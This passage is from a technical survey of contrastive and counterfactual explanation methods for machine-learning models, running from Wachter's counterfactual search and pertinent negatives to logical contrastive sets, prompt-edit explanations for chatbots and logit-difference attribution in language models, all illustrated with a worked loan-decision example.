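The first term measures how far the new score is from the wanted one, and is zero when they match. The second is the distance between the altered input and the original. The number λ sets how much the first term counts. When λ is small, the total is lowest when the input barely changes. Wachter and colleagues raise λ in steps until the score for x′ is close enough to the wanted one. The model's weights, which training adjusts to fit the data, stay fixed while the search adjusts one input to get the wanted output. The same software can run both training and this search.

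Everything then depends on the distance d. Wachter and colleagues suggest

d(x, x′) = Σₖ |xₖ − x′ₖ| / MADₖ,

where MADₖ is the median absolute deviation of feature k, meaning that half the people in the data lie within that distance of the median. Suppose half of a bank's applicants have debts within £4,000 of the median, and half have a number of missed payments within one of the median. Paying off £8,000 then costs 2 units and removing three missed payments costs 3. The division puts pounds and payments on a common scale, and it makes a change cheaper in a feature that varies a lot between people.

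Adding up absolute differences also tends to produce short explanations, because the search can put the whole change into whichever feature moves the score most. Changing one feature by 4 units gives a total of 4, the same as changing four features by 1 unit each. If the formula squared the differences, the totals would be 16 and 4, so the search would spread the change across several features.

Wachter and colleagues tried three distance measures on a small neural network that predicted law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grade average and score on the LSAT entrance exam. They asked what would have to differ about each student for the network to predict an average grade. The table shows the answers for two of the five students.

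| Distance measure | White student, grade average 2.7, LSAT 18.3 | Black student, grade average 3.3, LSAT 28.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Squared differences, unscaled | 8.4, 20.6, white | 5.3, 28.9, white |
| Squared differences, scaled | 2.9, 34.1, white | 3.4, 33.4, white |
| Absolute differences, scaled by MAD | 2.7, 34.9, white | 3.3, 33.5, white |

American grade averages normally stop at 4, so the first row describes students who cannot exist. Both scaled measures give possible students, and the last one doesn't change the grade average. In these results, the researchers had forced race to be 0 or 1. Without that constraint, the search returned values such as 0.3 and −1.0.

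The counterfactuals for the black student all change race, which is direct evidence that the prediction depended on it. But Wachter and colleagues warn that a counterfactual explanation that omits a feature does not show that the feature was irrelevant. The counterfactuals for the white student leave race unchanged, even though they come from the same network that used race in its prediction for the black student.

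### What is present and what is missing

The search above can raise or lower any feature. In *Explanations based on the Missing*, Dhurandhar, Chen and colleagues (2018) handle additions and removals separately, using two terms from medicine. A pertinent positive is a minimal part of the input that is enough by itself to produce the output. A pertinent negative is something that must be absent for the output to stay the same. For example, a patient with a cough, a cold and a fever but no sputum or chills probably has flu and not pneumonia. The cough, cold and fever might together be a pertinent positive. Sputum and chills are pertinent negatives, because adding them would change the diagnosis.

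On an otherwise blank loan form, missed payments give logits of 1.2 for decline, 0.2 for referral and −0.3 for approval. Decline has the highest logit, so missed payments are a pertinent positive for the refusal. Debt is also a pertinent positive, but only narrowly, with logits of 1.5 for decline and 1.4 for referral. The applicant has no pertinent negatives, because her form has no blanks to fill. The model referred her brother, whose form is the same except that it has no missed payments. Missed payments are a pertinent negative for him, because adding them would change his referral to a refusal.

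To find a pertinent negative for an input x₀, Dhurandhar and colleagues search for the addition δ that minimises

c·L + β‖δ‖₁ + ‖δ‖₂² + γ‖x₀ + δ − AE(x₀ + δ)‖₂².

L is the original output's score minus the highest score of any other output, with both scores computed on the altered input. It falls as another output's score rises relative to the original's, and stops falling once the other output leads by a chosen margin κ. The next two terms, which are the sum of the absolute changes, multiplied by β, and the sum of the squared changes, keep the additions few and small. The last term uses an autoencoder, AE, which is a network that compresses an input and then reconstructs it. AE reconstructs familiar kinds of input well, so a large error suggests that x₀ + δ doesn't look like real data. The constants c and γ weight the first and last terms.

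For a pertinent positive, δ is the part of the input to keep. The classifier and the autoencoder receive only that part, and the original output must lead every other output by at least κ. If κ were 0.5 in the loan example, missed payments would still qualify as a pertinent positive, but debt would not, because debt alone gives the original output a lead of only 0.1.

The team tested the method on handwritten digits, brain scans and company invoices. For one image of a 3, the pertinent negative was a short horizontal line at the top, which would have made the classifier read it as a 5. Experts reviewed 45 invoices and accepted 90.3% of the pertinent positives and 94.7% of the pertinent negatives, compared with 86.6% and 88.2% of the features that two attribution methods highlighted. The gap between the pertinent positives and either attribution method is equivalent to fewer than two invoices,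 and expert approval only measures plausibility. The researchers also fed the results back into the classifiers. Every pertinent positive kept the original output. Every pertinent negative changed it, as the search requires.

L compares the original output with any other, so the foil is whichever output takes the smallest change of input to reach. The invoice classifier rated invoices as low, medium or high risk. One medium-risk invoice needed a smaller change to become high risk than to become low risk, so the explanation was that the vendor was not on a list of forbidden parties. This doesn't help a vendor who wants to know why the invoice was not low risk.

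### Local foil trees

*Contrastive Explanations with Local Foil Trees* (van der Waa, Robeer and colleagues, 2018) describes a method that starts with a foil, which is either an output the user names or the model's second most likely output. The method samples or generates many inputs similar to the original, runs the model on them and records the outputs. It then uses these records to build a decision tree, a flowchart of questions about the features, that separates the foil from every other output. Inputs closer to the original are given more weight.

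Each path through the tree ends in a leaf. The method finds the leaf that the original input reaches, called the fact-leaf, and then the nearest leaf labelled with the foil, measuring distance by the number of questions between them. It drops questions that have the same answer on both paths, much as Lipton's difference condition drops shared causes, and the remaining questions form the explanation. Suppose a foil tree for referral asks first whether debt exceeds £5,000 and then whether there is more than one missed payment. The applicant answers yes to both, while the leaf for referral needs a yes and then a no. The answer about debt is the same on both paths, so the explanation is that with at most one missed payment she would have been referred to a human.

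Van der Waa and colleagues tried this with four kinds of classifier on three standard datasets with up to 13 features. The explanations contained 1.33 conditions on average. The trees agreed well with the models they imitated, with an average F1 score (a measure of classification accuracy with a maximum of 1) of 0.93. For three of the four classifiers on the diabetes data, the average length was below one condition, at 0.98, because the method sometimes found no difference between fact and foil and returned an empty explanation.

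The nearest leaf may also cover only a few inputs or misclassify many of its inputs. Van der Waa and colleagues suggest giving weight to a leaf's accuracy, though this makes explanations longer. *Tribe or Not?* (2023) describes a method for tweets that uses foil leaves and adds a real example to the rule. The example is the most similar tweet that falls in a foil leaf and that the classifier labelled correctly. Showing an actual tweet avoids the impossible cases that an unrestricted search can produce.

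A foil tree only approximates the model. Mittelstadt, Russell and Wachter (2018), in *Explaining Explanations in AI*, regard simplified models as useful for teaching professionals to predict a complex system, but remind readers of the maxim that all models are wrong. An easy safeguard is to change the input as the tree indicates and run the real model on the result.

### Sufficient reasons and contrastive sets

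Logicians avoid using a stand-in model by translating the original model into logical formulas. A solver, a program that checks whether a set of conditions can all hold at once, can then determine whether any input with certain values gets a different output. Its answer covers every possible input, whereas a foil tree depends on a sample of inputs.

Ignatiev, Narodytska and colleagues (2020), in *On Relating 'Why?' and 'Why Not?' Explanations*, use this approach to define two kinds of explanation. A sufficient reason is a minimal set of features whose values guarantee the output, whatever values the other features take. A contrastive explanation, in their sense, is a minimal set of features that can change the output if their values change while all the others stay the same. A set is minimal if removing any feature would stop it from meeting the definition. Iser (2024), in *Automated Explanation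 Selection for Scientific Discovery*, notes that the literature also has a stricter version, which requires the fewest features of any such set.

Suppose another bank declines applicants who have high debt and either missed payments or a short history, and one applicant has all three. The sufficient reasons for the refusal are {high debt, missed payments} and {high debt, short history}. Each pair guarantees the refusal, but high debt alone does not.

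The applicant could avoid the refusal by removing the debt. If she keeps the debt, she has to remove both the missed payments and the short history, since either one triggers the rule. The contrastive sets are therefore {debt} and {missed payments, short history}. Both are minimal, but only {debt} is the smallest, because it has one element instead of two.

Each contrastive set shares at least one feature with every sufficient reason, because any sufficient reason left unchanged would still guarantee the refusal. A set that shares at least one member with every set in a family is a hitting set of that family. Ignatiev and colleagues proved that the contrastive sets are exactly the minimal hitting sets of the sufficient reasons, and vice versa. Their proof builds on Raymond Reiter's work from the 1980s on diagnosing faults.

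This works in both directions for the rule. Debt alone hits both {debt, missed payments} and {debt, short history}; without debt, it takes both missed payments and short history. Hitting both {debt} and {missed payments, short history} takes debt and either of the others. An explainer who has one complete family can therefore calculate the other. If a contrastive set has only one member, as {debt} does, that member must appear in every sufficient reason.

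The loan classifier has three outputs, so a change that overturns a refusal may not produce an approval. If each entry can only be present or blank, the refusal has one contrastive set, {missed payments}. This is also its only sufficient reason, because the classifier declines any application with missed payments, whatever else is on the form. But blanking that entry only changes the output to referral. Ignatiev and colleagues call an explanation with a named foil "targeted". To find one, they let every feature vary, then return features one at a time to their actual values as long as the foil can still be reached. With approval as the foil, income and address can return to their actual values, but debt, missed payments and short history cannot, so all three belong to the explanation.

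The loan example shows why the duality theorem does not cover targeted explanations. The minimal hitting sets of {debt, missed payments, short history} are the three individual features. Any one of them is enough to rule out approval, but debt is not enough to guarantee a refusal, since a form with only debt and income filled in goes to referral by 1.8 to 1.7. Debt is therefore not a sufficient reason for refusal, which would have to hold whatever else was on the form. It is still a pertinent positive, because it leads to a refusal when everything else is blank.

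Ignatiev and colleagues listed every contrastive set and every sufficient reason for each case in six datasets, using models made of many small decision trees. The average number of contrastive sets per case ranged from 2.0 on a dataset of loans to 66.8 on German credit data. These sets were small, averaging between 1.4 and 3.6 features, and sufficient reasons tended to be larger. Iser points out that finding either kind of explanation is NP-hard for models of this type, so the time needed can grow very quickly in the worst case.

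The team also used contrastive sets to examine a classifier that separated real images of handwritten digits from computer-generated ones. For one real image of a 6, changing a single pixel often changed the output, and many such pixels lay at the edge. The program that made the fakes sometimes left grey pixels there, where real images rarely have them. The classifier had picked up this defect, so an engineer could use the contrastive sets to find a shortcut that had little to do with digits.

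### Two cases side by side in logic

These contrastive sets describe changes to one case. *Why this and not that?* (Geibinger, Jaakkola and colleagues, 2025) instead formalises contrasts between two actual cases with different outputs. Each answer has three parts: a formula true of the first case, a corresponding formula true of the second, and a context that both cases share. Together with the context, the first formula must guarantee the first output and rule out the second, and the second formula must guarantee the second output and rule out the first. The answer must be as short as possible in total. Among the shortest answers, the best puts the most into the shared context, which keeps the two explanations parallel.

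For the applicant and her brother, the differing formulas are "missed payments" and "no missed payments". Her missed payments alone guarantee the refusal, but his lack of them does not guarantee the referral, because the model would approve someone who also had an income, no debt and a long history. One suitable context is that both have an income and a debt, since the model refers anyone with those two entries and no missed payments, whatever else the form contains.

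A contrastive set would have included missed payments and left out this background. Geibinger and colleagues give the example of a cat and a dog. Neither can fly, so that fact doesn't belong in the differing formulas, but it may belong in the context because it distinguishes both from crows. They also define versions in which only one case is actual and the solver has to construct the second, and show that one of these versions yields a contrastive set with the fewest possible features.

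### Editing texts and prompts

The natural small change to a text classifier's input is an edit of a few words. Wachter and colleagues credit an early version of this method to Martens and Provost, who looked for words to remove from a web page so that a classifier would no longer label it as adult content. Later tools can also replace words. Polyjuice, for instance, generates altered sentences, but a person first has to choose the type of edit, such as negation.

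A chatbot has no fixed list of outputs, so it is less clear when its output has changed. *CELL your Model* (Luss, Miehling and Dhurandhar, 2024) has the user supply a scoring function that compares the new response with the original one. It might measure how strongly the two contradict each other, or how much less helpful the new one is. The explanation is the smallest edit to the prompt that pushes the score past a threshold. For example, Llama-3.1-8B answered a question about right-wing conservatism by suggesting that political trends are complex. When the prompt asked only about conservatism, the model gave a contradictory answer.

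The simpler of the two algorithms divides the prompt into words or short phrases. For each one, it masks the text, has a second language model fill the gap, sends the new prompt to the chatbot and scores the response. It then keeps the edit with the best score and repeats the process on the remaining pieces. This takes too many calls for a long document. The main algorithm, CELL, works within a fixed number of calls. It starts from several edited prompts, tries variations on each, keeps the most promising and uses more of its calls on those.

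CELL found a less preferred response for 88% to 95% of 500 short prompts and a contradictory one for 58% to 79%, depending on the model and the length of the pieces. The edits averaged 16% to 32% of the prompt's length in words. For comparison, the researchers asked a language model to rewrite each prompt so that the response would contradict the original response. This succeeded in at most 15% of cases, compared with at least 75% for CELL in the same test.

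The comparison favours CELL because a contradiction classifier determined success, and CELL had used that kind of score as its target. Another language model, used to judge whether the edited prompts stayed close in meaning to the originals, chose CELL's prompts over the rewritten ones in 51% to 61% of cases. Luss and colleagues did not test whether people understood the chatbot better after seeing an edit.

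A chatbot can also give different responses to the same prompt, so a search that tries many prompts can pick out a response that differs only by chance. Showing that the edit mattered would require sampling several responses to each prompt. The edit may also change what the prompt asks for. In another example from Luss and colleagues, the chatbot gave an informative answer when the prompt mentioned the most important part of its job instead of the worst part. They attribute this to safety guardrails, which may be right, but the edited prompt also asks a different question.

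### Where the nearest change misleads

The impossible grade averages are a mild case of a general problem. In image recognition, algorithms that search for the smallest change usually find adversarial examples, which are images with alterations that people can barely see but that change the output completely. Wachter and colleagues describe these alterations as counterfactual explanations. Such an alteration correctly identifies the nearest point where the output changes, but is almost no help in understanding why the model recognised a dog. Wachter and colleagues suspect that the altered images lie slightly outside the range of real images, so the search must find an input that is both close to the original and could exist.

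Limits on each feature, autoencoders and models that fill gaps in text all push the search toward realistic inputs, but none guarantees them. Dhurandhar and colleagues used no autoencoder for the brain scans because they had too few scans to train one. Limits on single features also allow impossible combinations. The method of Wachter and colleagues treats features as independent, so it could reduce a woman's age without reducing her number of pregnancies. They defend this for someone checking a record for mistakes, since a clerk can enter one figure wrongly and the rest correctly, but it is harder to defend when the explanation is used as advice.

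Many different changes may also be about equally small. Wachter and colleagues start their search from several random points because it can settle on different solutions, and they suggest showing people a varied selection. The German credit data, with its average of 66.8 contrastive sets, shows how many options there can be, although those sets are minimal but not all equally near. Reporting only the nearest change hides the others and can make explanations unstable. Suppose clearing the debt is a change of 2.0 units for one applicant and raising her income is a change of 2.1, while a nearly identical applicant has the two distances reversed. The first would hear only about debt and the second only about income.

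A change that only just crosses the boundary can also stop working if the model changes slightly. Without missed payments, referral scores 2.8 and decline 2.6. Suppose the bank retrains the model and debt now adds 1.1 to referral instead of 1.4. The model still declines the original application, but it now also declines the version without missed payments, by 2.6 to 2.5, so the earlier explanation would mislead an applicant who had relied on it. A safety margin like κ helps when the search can find an input well past the boundary, but here no combination of present and blank entries gives referral a lead above 0.2.

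The easiest failure to notice is a change that the person cannot make. A student can't change race to get a better prediction, and the loan applicant can't go back and make the payments she missed. A designer can hold such features fixed during the search. But with missed payments fixed, blanking any combination of the applicant's other entries still leaves her refused. She could try to earn more, but if the income contributions grew in proportion to her income, she would need more than five times her present income for referral and more than 6.4 times for approval.

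Holding a feature fixed also removes evidence of its effect on the prediction. If Wachter and colleagues had kept race fixed in their search, the black students would have received advice about exam scores that didn't reveal that race affected the prediction. A bank could reasonably hold missed payments fixed when it advises an applicant on what to do next. But someone checking the model for discrimination should let the search change every feature, including those no applicant can change.

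## Explaining why one output scored higher than another

The bank can also explain the refusal without changing the application. It subtracts the foil's logit from the fact's logit and works out how much each feature contributed to the gap. The bank can do the subtraction one feature at a time because the loan model calculates each logit by adding up the features' contributions.

| Feature | Decline | Decline minus refer | Decline minus approve |
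|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 0.2 | −0.2 | −0.7 |
| Debt | 1.5 | 0.1 | 2.1 |
| Missed payments | 1.2 | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| Short credit history | 0.8 | −0.1 | 0.6 |
| Address | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| **Total** | **3.8** | **0.8** | **3.5** |

The last two columns show that the leading cause depends on the foil. When the foil is referral, missed payments matter most. They contribute more than decline's whole lead, because income and a short credit history slightly favour referral. When the foil is approval, debt matters most, contributing 2.1 points of decline's 3.5-point lead. The direction of a feature's effect can also depend on the foil, since the short history favours decline over approval. Address adds the same amount to every logit, so it doesn't affect either comparison.

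A logit difference also converts to odds, the scale that statisticians use for weight of evidence. Raising *e* to the power of 0.8 gives about 2.2, so decline is 2.2 times as probable as referral under the model, and it is 33 times as probable as approval. Neither figure depends on the third output, so a subtraction can be misleading as advice. For example, removing debt and missed payments would put approval ahead of decline, but referral would still score highest.

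### Projecting onto the contrast direction

A deep network doesn't add up contributions from named features, but its last step usually works in the same way as the loan model. The earlier layers turn the input into a long list of numbers, the hidden state h. The final layer holds a list of weights w for each output, and the output's logit is w·h, the sum of the products of matching entries. Jacovi, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021), in *Contrastive Explanations for Model Interpretability*, use this to isolate the part of the hidden state that separates the fact from the foil. The gap between the two logits is

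w_fact·h − w_foil·h = (w_fact − w_foil)·h = u·h,

where u, the contrast direction, is the fact's weights minus the foil's. The model prefers the fact to the foil exactly when u·h is positive.

Suppose that v is a direction at right angles to u, so that v·u = 0. Then v·w_fact = v·w_foil, which means that moving the hidden state along v changes both logits by the same amount and leaves the gap as it was. Jacovi and colleagues can therefore discard everything at right angles to u and keep only the projection of h onto u:

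C(h) = (u·h / u·u) u.

The loan model has no earlier layers, so its hidden state is the form itself, with a 1 for each of the five entries. With referral as the foil, u is the "decline minus refer" column, u·h is 0.8 and u·u is 1.06. The projection multiplies that column by 0.8/1.06, or about 0.75. The projected form gets logits of 0.93 for decline and 0.13 for referral, instead of 3.8 and 3.0, but the gap is still 0.8.

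In a deep network, the entries of the hidden state have no names, so a person can't read the projection as an explanation. Jacovi and colleagues attach it to something readable by removing a word or a concept and measuring the change in the fact's share of the two probabilities:

effect = p_fact / (p_fact + p_foil) before the removal, minus the same share after it.

When decline is compared with referral, removing missed payments from the loan application lowers decline's share from 0.69 to 0.45, an effect of 0.24, while removing debt has an effect of only 0.02. When decline is compared with approval, removing debt has an effect of 0.17 and removing missed payments has an effect of 0.09. The share depends only on the gap between the two logits, which the projection preserves, so an engineer who wants only the effect can skip the projection.

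In 2021, Jacovi and colleagues applied the measure to a version of RoBERTa, a 2019 language model, that judged whether the first sentence in a pair entails the second, contradicts it or does neither (neutral). Researchers knew that such models tend to answer "entailment" when the first sentence contains all the main words of the second. The team removed information about this overlap from the hidden state by repeatedly deleting the directions that a linear classifier could use to detect it. This shifted entailment's share by 0.433 against neutral but by only 0.006 against contradiction. Word overlap was therefore a reason for the model to choose entailment over neutral, but hardly a reason to choose it over contradiction. Consistent with this, the model labelled 6.3% of the overlapping pairs neutral and 29.2% contradictory.

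Naming the foil can also help an auditor find discrimination. Jacovi and colleagues trained another model to identify people's professions from short biographies, then masked the names and pronouns. Where the model had predicted "paralegal", masking them lowered the share of paralegal against attorney by an average of 10.5 percentage points, but against composer by only 0.02. In the data, 9% of the paralegals and 62% of the attorneys were men. The model apparently used signs of gender to separate two professions with otherwise similar biographies. An auditor who averaged over all 26 foils could easily miss this.

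The concept-removal method works only on the last layer and removes only information that a linear classifier can detect. If removing a concept has no effect, the model may still have used it in an earlier layer. Jacovi and colleagues suspect this happened when they tried to remove information about negation words such as "no" and got inconclusive results. They then rewrote sentences by hand to add a negation without changing the meaning, which shifted the model toward contradiction by 0.195 against entailment and 0.051 against neutral.

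### Contrast in next-word prediction

A language model chooses each token, a word or part of a word, from a vocabulary of tens of thousands. Yin and Neubig (2022) argue in *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations* that ordinary attributions explain these choices badly because they mix the evidence for every property of the chosen word. For example, GPT-2 continued "Can you stop the dog from" with "barking". An ordinary attribution mostly highlights "from", which explains why the next word ends in "-ing" but not why it is "barking". A contrastive explanation of why the model chose "barking" rather than "crying" highlights "dog". If the alternative is "walking", the explanation highlights "stop", because people more often want to stop something unpleasant.

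Their change to the mathematics is small. An ordinary gradient method measures how fast the model's score q for the target token y_t changes with each input token xᵢ. The contrastive version measures how fast the gap between the target and the foil y_f changes:

g*(xᵢ) = ∇ₓᵢ [q(y_t | x) − q(y_f | x)].

Yin and Neubig turn this gradient into a number for each input token in two ways. The gradient norm adds up the absolute values of the gradient's entries, which measures a token's influence but not whether it favours the target or the foil. Gradient × input multiplies the gradient by the numbers that represent the token, and the sign of the result shows which of the two the token favours. A third method, erasure, blanks out each token in turn and measures how much the gap shrinks. This measures the effect directly but requires running the model again for every token. On the loan model, gradient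 × input and erasure both give exactly the columns in the table above.

To test the explanations, Yin and Neubig used sentences in which grammar determines which word the model should rely on. In "Katherine can't help herself", for example, "Katherine" rules out "himself". They scored each method by how highly it ranked the right word, with 1 for a perfect ranking. On sentences about the gender of pronouns, the contrastive version of gradient × input raised the score for GPT-2 from 0.47 to 0.79. But on some sentences where the deciding word came immediately before the target, as in "that store", it lowered the score from 0.98 to 0.60. Ordinary gradient × input tends to highlight the preceding word whether or not it is relevant, so it scores well when that word is the right one. Contrast generally helped more when the deciding word was further from the target.

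They also asked ten graduate students in machine learning to predict which of two words GPT-2 had preferred. Each student judged 40 sentences for each of ten word pairs, which gave 4,000 answers.

| Explanation shown | Correct predictions | Explanations rated useful |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61.4% | – |
| Gradient × input | 64.0% | 62.1% |
| Contrastive gradient × input | 65.6% | 63.9% |
| Erasure | 63.1% | 46.5% |
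| Contrastive erasure | 64.6% | 64.9% |

The contrastive versions improved accuracy by about 1.5 percentage points, which was barely significant (p = 0.05). For erasure, contrast raised the share of explanations that students found useful by 18 points, so it made the explanations much more convincing but only slightly more informative. Students did no better than guessing on the cases an engineer most needs to understand, those where GPT-2 had preferred the wrong word. Their accuracy on those sentences was between 47% and 52% in every condition.

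Because the vocabulary is large, it is hard to choose which foil to use. Yin and Neubig partly addressed this by computing explanations for 10,000 foils and grouping the foils whose explanations were similar. When the target was "he", one group contained "she", "her" and "herself". An explainer could perhaps give one explanation for each group instead of one for each word.

### Speech, and how to compare two probabilities

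The same approach works for images and sound. *Explanatory Paradigms in Neural Networks* (AlRegib and Prabhushankar, 2022) illustrates it with a picture of a spoonbill, a pink wading bird. If the foil is a flamingo, the explanation highlights the neck, which lacks a flamingo's S-shape. If the foil is a fox, it highlights the whole bird.

*The Unheard Alternative* (Conti, Fucci and colleagues, 2025) presented the first contrastive explanations for speech-to-text models. It studied translation from English into languages that mark gender. When a speaker says "I was curious", an Italian translation needs either the feminine "curiosa" or the masculine "curioso", and the model may choose based on the sound of the voice. To find which sounds influence the choice, the method masks different parts of the recording's spectrogram, a picture of its frequencies over time, and records how the probabilities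 of the two words change.

The team compared two formulas for scoring these changes. If p is a word's probability with the full recording and p̃ its probability with part of the recording masked, the difference scorer is

(p_target − p̃_target) − (p_foil − p̃_foil).

The relative scorer is the effect measure of Jacovi and colleagues, applied to sound:

p_target / (p_target + p_foil) − p̃_target / (p̃_target + p̃_foil).

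An invented example shows why the choice of scorer matters. Suppose the model gives "curiosa" a probability of 0.90 and "curioso" 0.01. Masking the sound of the word "curious" removes the evidence for what was said and halves both probabilities, to 0.45 and 0.005. Masking a stretch that reveals the speaker's pitch changes them to 0.80 and 0.08. The difference scorer gives 0.445 to the first stretch and 0.17 to the second, so it ranks the word above the pitch. The relative scorer gives them 0 and 0.08, so it ranks the pitch above the word, which is the right order for a question about gender.

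The difference scorer fails here because it subtracts probabilities, and the foil's probability is too small to affect the result. Subtracting logits avoids this problem, since halving both probabilities leaves the gap between the logits unchanged.

Conti and colleagues tested both scorers on 975 words in English-to-French translations by deleting the parts of the recording that each had ranked highest. If those parts matter only for gender, the model should still produce the word's masculine or feminine form, but switch from one to the other. When they deleted the top 2% of the recording as ranked by the difference scorer, the model produced either form in fewer than 20% of cases. With the relative scorer, it still did so in more than 30% of cases after they deleted 20%. Among the feminine words that remained, over 70% became masculine when they deleted the top 5%.

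Only about 30% of masculine words ever became feminine. Conti and colleagues suggest that the model uses masculine forms by default, so there would be no specific sound to delete. They did not test this. If they are right, the 70% figure is harder to interpret, because almost any damage to the recording might push the model toward masculine forms. Another kind of model switched between the genders more evenly, at rates of 30% to 60% in both directions.

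The team had to calculate probabilities for whole words because the model builds words out of tokens. It writes the Italian "studentessa" (female student) as "studente" plus "ssa". Multiplying token probabilities gave the masculine "studente" 0.908 and "studentessa" 0.899, although the model had chosen the feminine. The figure for "studente" was too high because it included cases where "ssa" would follow. Counting "studente" only when a new word came next reduced it to 0.004.

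### How far contrastive and ordinary attributions differ

If contrastive and non-contrastive attributions usually agree, specifying a foil gains little. *Rather a Nurse than a Physician* (Eberle, Chalkidis and colleagues, 2023) compared them on four text-classification tasks. One method it used was layer-wise relevance propagation, which starts with an output score and divides it among the parts of each earlier layer until it reaches the input words. The contrastive version started with the difference between two logits.

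With only two outputs, the two versions correlated at above 0.99, probably because evidence for one output is already evidence against the other. The table shows the rank correlations for tasks with more outputs. Each model has a range because the team tested three sizes.

| Model | Medical professions (5 outputs) | Animal classes (8 outputs) |
|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 0.88–0.93 | 0.97–0.99 |
| GPT-2 | 0.74–0.78 | 0.70–0.86 |
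| T5 | 0.38–0.62 | 0.54–0.79 |

Agreement is very high for RoBERTa and much lower for T5, which generates its answer as text instead of choosing from a fixed list. Eberle and colleagues conclude that contrast is probably more useful for models that generate text. They also found that the two versions were more alike when the model's confidence in its answer was higher.

The loan example follows the same pattern. The "decline" column has a rank correlation of 0.9 with "decline minus approve" but only 0.6 with "decline minus refer". Approval is so improbable that contrasting with it barely changes the order of the features, whereas referral is almost as probable as decline and has many of the same causes. A foil is therefore most informative when its probability is close to that of the actual output.

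Conti and colleagues found that the choice of formula matters too. In their French translations, the correlation with ordinary maps was 0.93 for maps from the difference scorer but only 0.33 for those from the relative scorer. The gap was similar for other models and languages. But subtracting probabilities cannot explain the high agreement for RoBERTa, because Eberle and colleagues subtracted logits.

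An attribution that names no alternative output can still contain an implicit contrast. In *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models*, Nguyen (2026) explained the same output tokens by their logits, probabilities and log-probabilities. Across 120 questions, the resulting rankings of the input tokens correlated at only 0.47 to 0.62. Unlike a token's logit, its log-probability also depends on the logits of every rival token, because probabilities must add up to 1. The gradient of the log-probability is therefore the gradient of the token's logit minus the probability-weighted average of the gradients of all the logits.

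On the loan model, the gradient attribution for the log-probability of decline is therefore 0.30 times the "decline minus refer" column plus 0.02 times the "decline minus approve" column. Missed payments score 0.33 and debt 0.07, whereas debt ranks first for the plain logit. An engineer who chose log-probability would mainly be explaining why the model had not referred the applicant, perhaps without realising it.

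Eberle and colleagues also tested whether people's explanations depend on the foil. They showed annotators 100 biographies and asked them to highlight the words that explained why somebody was a nurse, for example, or why they were a nurse rather than a physician. Three people annotated each biography for each question. They highlighted eight words on average for the plain question and four for the contrastive one. For a surgeon, they dropped "medical degree" when the foil was physician, because physicians have one too. But annotators who answered different questions agreed with one another about as well as annotators who answered the same question. Contrastive and non-contrastive model attributions also matched the human highlights about equally well.

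Eberle and colleagues conclude from this that people do not necessarily explain contrastively. The evidence seems mixed, since naming a foil halved the length of the explanations, and people who answered the plain question may also have had another profession in mind. The annotators were also explaining why a label suited a biography, not why a model had chosen it, so their highlights can show whether an attribution is plausible but not whether it is faithful.

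### Logit differences in large language models

Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild*, used logit differences to investigate why large language models scored a wrong token above a right one in failures on four standard benchmarks. They calculated each difference with the same contrast direction as Jacovi and colleagues, the wrong token's weights minus the right token's, then traced it back through the layers to the prompt using a form of relevance propagation.

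One prompt asked for a travel itinerary in Shakespearean style without any commas. Qwen3-0.6B, a small model, soon wrote a comma where " and" would have been acceptable. The attribution showed that the word "commas" in the instruction had not counted against writing one, although it did in the larger Qwen3-4B. The most common pattern across all four benchmarks was that the model gave too little weight to a relevant part of the prompt.

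Only about 200 of the 926 failures suited the method, because it needs a single pair of tokens. Several language models proposed the first token at which each answer went wrong, and people checked the proposals. Substituting the foil for that token had to correct the answer. The researchers also required a logit gap of more than 1 to ensure that the model's preference was clear. On the benchmarks for following instructions, writing code and acting as an agent, 17% to 21% of failures met these conditions, compared with 41% on the mathematics benchmark.

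Among the usable cases, the highlighted words in the prompt were enough to explain most failures outside mathematics. The researchers judged this themselves by looking at the highlights, although two of them checked each finding. There is also some evidence that the highlights are faithful, because masking about two of the highest-ranked tokens was enough on average to make the model stop preferring the wrong output. In mathematics, many errors remained unexplained even after the team traced the score gap through the layers. For example, when continuing a calculation of 1.0175 to the power of 20, Qwen3-0.6B chose the digit 0 instead of 1. Highlighting parts of the prompt does little to explain faulty arithmetic, which happens inside the model.

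Other researchers use the logit difference to study a model's internal parts. *Conversations* (2025) describes a test that uses two prompts, one that leads to the desired token and one that does not. The test copies a part's internal values from the first run into the second and measures how much the logit difference between the desired and undesired tokens changes. A large change indicates that the part influences the choice.

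It helps to fix the foil before running an experiment like this. *Understanding MoE Decisions Beyond Gradients* (2026) does so because altering the model's computation may change which rival is strongest, and the measured gap would then jump for reasons unrelated to the original question. In the loan example, the strongest rival to decline is referral, but it becomes approval once the debt, missed payments and short history are all removed.

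A subtraction can also compare two prompts instead of two outputs. *Contrastive Projection* (2026) takes the words that a model's internal state favours after "The capital of Japan is" and subtracts those it favours after "The currency of Japan is". The words that stand out are capital cities, such as Tokyo and London, and the reverse subtraction gives currencies. Like the applicant's comparison with her brother, this compares two real cases. It shows how the model treats the two prompts differently, but it doesn't explain why the model answered "Tokyo" rather than "Kyoto", which would require a foil for the same prompt.

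## Simplicity: how it is measured and what it costs

The bank can explain why the model declined the application rather than approving it by reporting four contributions: debt (2.1), missed payments (1.5), a short credit history (0.6) and income (−0.7). Four numbers fit easily into a letter, but a model with hundreds of features can produce a list too long for most people to finish. Explanation methods therefore need a way to measure an explanation's size and a rule for where to stop.

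### What to count

The easiest way to measure simplicity is to count features, which in a linear explanation means counting the nonzero weights. This method treats every feature as equally hard to grasp, so "debt" and "change in the ratio of debt to income since last year" each count as one.

The simplicity of rules and decision trees can be measured by counting conditions or by finding the depth, which is the largest number of questions on any path. A tree that asks three yes-or-no questions on every path can have eight leaves and seven different questions, but each applicant answers only three of them. The tree may therefore give a short explanation of one refusal even if a description of the whole model is long. Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, observe that a tree with 5,000 nodes is clearly harder to understand than one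 with five, but that it is unclear whether designers should first cut the number of nodes or shorten the paths.

Psychologists usually measure an explanation's simplicity by counting its causes. Pacer and Lombrozo (2017), in *Ockham's Razor Cuts to the Root*, distinguish node simplicity, the number of causes in an explanation, from root simplicity, the number of causes that the explanation leaves unexplained. Suppose the applicant lost her job, then fell into debt and missed payments as a result. This explanation has three causes, but only the job loss is unexplained. If the debt and the missed payments arose separately, the explanation has two causes, both unexplained. The second explanation is simpler by node simplicity, but the first is simpler by root simplicity. In four experiments, people preferred explanations with fewer unexplained causes.

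That preference could mislead an explainer. The job loss explains how the applicant got into difficulty, but the loan form has no entry for employment, so the model didn't use that fact. Mentioning it might make the explanation more satisfying but less faithful.

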